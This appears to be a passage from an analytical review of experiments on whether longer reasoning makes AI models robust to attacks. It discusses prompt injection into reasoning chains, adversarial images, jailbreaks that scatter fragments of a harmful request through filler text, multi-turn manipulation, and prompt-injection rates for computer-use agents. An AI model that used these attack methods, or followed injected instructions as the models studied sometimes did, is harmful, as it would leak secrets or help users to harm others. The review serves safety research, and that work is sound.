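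Checking is most likely to be easier when the task is to protect a secret key, because a draft either contains the key or does not. But the prompts also included an explicit instruction to protect the key, and the experiment did not separate the effect of checking a draft from the effect of remembering that instruction.

### When every step is another chance to fail

Longer reasoning reduced robustness instead of improving it when Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself. They counted a chain as a failure if it contained forbidden content anywhere, even if the final answer was right. By this measure, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to injected instructions fell from about 90% at 100 tokens to below 20% at 16,000.

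Their explanation is that each further step is a further chance of failure. If every step fails with probability q, independently of the others, a chain of T steps avoids failure with probability (1 − q)^T. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^T.

| Failure rate per step, q | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 15% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 80% |
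| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | practically 100% |

A robustness of 90% at 100 tokens corresponds to a q of about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, robustness would fall to about 35% at 1,000 tokens and to almost zero at 16,000. Measured robustness also falls, but the results are reported too loosely to confirm that q is constant.

Part of the reversal follows from how the researchers measured failure. A chain cut off at 100 tokens is the beginning of the chain the model would have written with a larger budget, so a forbidden word that has appeared cannot disappear later. More reasoning therefore can't lower the count, and the experiment's finding is how much the count rises. The theories about rules that take a lot of computation, sequential steps and checking don't apply here, because they concern the final answer.

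How much the reversal matters depends on the attacker's aim. A leaked key or dangerous instructions do damage as soon as the attacker can read them, while an injected command that the model considers and then rejects usually does none. Even when the reasoning is hidden, the risk remains if the model can act while it reasons. When Wu and colleagues let models write simulated calls to outside software in their reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning's robustness fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning lengthened from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

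The formula also assumes that failures are permanent. If only the final answer counts, and a chain that has gone wrong recovers with probability r at each step, then the probability of a wrong answer approaches q/(q + r) instead of 1. This limit is about 2% when q = 0.001 and r = 0.05. The same model can therefore give safer answers and less safe reasoning as its chain gets longer.

In formal models of error propagation, whether errors build up depends on a similar balance. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) models a chain of sub-questions and answers in which each answer adds an error of up to d. The parameter δ measures how strongly earlier errors affect the next sub-question, and φ measures how strongly an error in a sub-question affects its answer. With δ = 0.5 and φ = 1, the bound on the error in the sub-questions never exceeds d. With δ = 1 and φ = 2, the bound is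 d, then 3d, then 7d, and it reaches 1,023d after ten steps.

*Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* concludes that longer chains tolerate larger changes to the input, but its assumptions do not support this. The earlier example, in which each step halved the error and added 0.1, started from an error of 1. In the paper's model, the original and altered chains start from the same blank state, so the error starts at 0. With the example's numbers, the bound is 0.1 after one step, then rises to 0.15 and 0.175, and approaches 0.2. More steps would reduce the bound only if the error started above 0.2. The paper's experiments found that a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason gave more consistent answers to reworded prompts than the ordinary version, but it was also more accurate, which tends to make answers agree.

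### When the attack damages the evidence

Longer reasoning gave little protection against altered images. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes results from Zaremba and colleagues in which attacks made for other models fooled a version of o1 with vision 46% of the time, and 39% at the highest level of reasoning reported. McDonald, Lei and colleagues propose that computation at inference helps more when the components of an attacked input are closer to the training data. A model can reason its way to applying a rule only if it still represents the input well enough to follow instructions about it.

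One experiment compared three related models on 200 attacked photographs and their unaltered originals. LLaVA had no robust training, FARE had a lightly retrained image encoder, and Delta2 came from the web-scale training in *Double Visual Defense*. Each model chose among 30 labels, with or without first writing a description of the image.

| Model | Unaltered images, without → with reasoning | Attacked images, without → with reasoning |
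|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

Robust training alone raised accuracy on attacked images by 24 points (Delta2 compared with LLaVA), while reasoning alone raised LLaVA's accuracy by 6.5. Combining the two gave the highest accuracy, so computation complemented robust training but did not replace it. The evidence that reasoning helps robust models more is weaker. The gains from reasoning were 6.5, 9.5 and 11 points, or 13, 19 and 22 photographs. McDonald and colleagues tested whether each gain differed from zero, but not whether the gains differed from one another.

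Other experiments gave similar results. InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model built on a language model with 20 billion parameters, benefited significantly from thousands of reasoning tokens only after researchers made its image encoder robust. Some robustly trained versions gained little from further reasoning, perhaps because robust training had already provided most of the available benefit.

In a third experiment, the attacker used gradients to change an image until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as calling a ball a cube. The defender told the model to trust a correct caption over the image, and repeated the caption to use more computation. Under the larger of two perturbation limits, the attacker needed an average of 25 steps against Delta2 without this defence, 51 with one caption and 63 with five. Against LLaVA, it needed 6, 7 and 7. Most of Delta2's gain came with the first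 caption, which also supplied new information. Repeating the caption adds no sequential steps, so the theory of serial computation cannot explain the rest of the gain.

The failure of longer reasoning to help with ordinary image encoders fits a known limit of the theory that robust rules require more computation. The theory applies only if the relevant information survives the attack, which an ordinary encoder does not guarantee. For example, LLaVA described an attacked picture of a water bird as a person swimming, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given only that description, chose "seashore" whether it reasoned briefly or at length.

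McDonald and colleagues have no formal measure of how closely an attacked input resembles the training data. Their hypothesis therefore predicts which models should benefit more, but not by how much.

### Harm that the model has to infer

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest experimental match to a robust rule that takes a lot of computation. The researchers split harmful requests into fragments, none of which contained the whole request, and scattered them through unrelated text. They then asked the model, in neutral terms, to combine the information. This question looks harmless on its own, so the model must reconstruct the harmful request before it can judge it.

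Across 15 models, an average of 95% of responses were safe when a 64,000-token text contained the request in full, but only 40% to 45% were safe when the model had to infer it. More reasoning narrowed the gap. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the share of safe responses at that length rose from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. Without the unrelated text, it rose from 72% at low effort to 91% at medium and 92% at high. The low-effort figures should be treated with caution, because the paper also gives a low-effort average of 27% over three text lengths, which is impossible if the shares at two of those lengths are 72% and 12%.

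Harder inferences gained more from extra effort, as the theories of costly rules and sequential steps would both predict. Yet the hardest structure has only four fragments and one unstated connecting idea, which a network with dozens of layers might well handle in a single pass. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, reconstructed harmless requests of the same form with 95% to 100% accuracy but often answered the harmful ones. Its written reasoning showed it assembling a harmful request without recognizing the harm in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. The model therefore often failed to apply a known rule to a conclusion it had reached itself. This failure fits mismatched generalization at least as well as it fits a limit on what the network can compute.

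The content of the reasoning also matters. *RAPO* (2026) reports that refusals contained a larger share of reasoning about safety than successful jailbreaks, and that this share shrank as attacks became more complex. This correlation doesn't show that reasoning about safety causes refusals, since a model that is about to refuse will naturally write more about safety. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that reason in a few internal vectors instead of text. Misleading prefixes noticeably changed those vectors in text models. In the image models tested, replacing or removing the vectors often barely affected the answer. This fits the theorems on blank tokens, which show that extra positions cannot replace a chain whose contents matter.

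*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine reasoning models with attacks spread over several messages. Most resisted better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine. Long reasoning also made the models overconfident, so a defence based on their confidence failed. This counts against easier checking as an explanation, at least when the model's own confidence is the check.

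### Reasoning compared with training and size

Tests of newer agents show smaller effects from simply switching reasoning on or off. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarizes Anthropic's results for agents that operate a computer while an attacker tries to plant instructions. The figures are success rates for a single attempt.

| Model | With extended reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 20.0% |
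| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.39% |

Reasoning changed the attack success rate by at most 2.4 points, while the rate for Mythos Preview was about 40 times lower than for Opus 4.6. In browser tests of Claude Opus 4.8 with added safeguards, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time with reasoning and never without it, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. The later Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports. These results don't favor any one of the theories. The agents already work over many steps, so turning extra reasoning on or off is a weak test of what a longer chain makes possible.

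The experiments also cannot show how many parameters a given amount of reasoning replaces, because the models differ in training and possibly in size. Size alone has been an unreliable defence. Zaremba and colleagues cite one study in which larger language models without special training were only modestly and inconsistently more robust, and another in which jailbreak robustness fell as training computation rose. In McDonald and colleagues' tests, a vision model with 90 billion parameters scored 63.5% on unaltered photographs and 27.0% on attacked ones, and reasoning raised the score on attacked photographs by half a percentage point.
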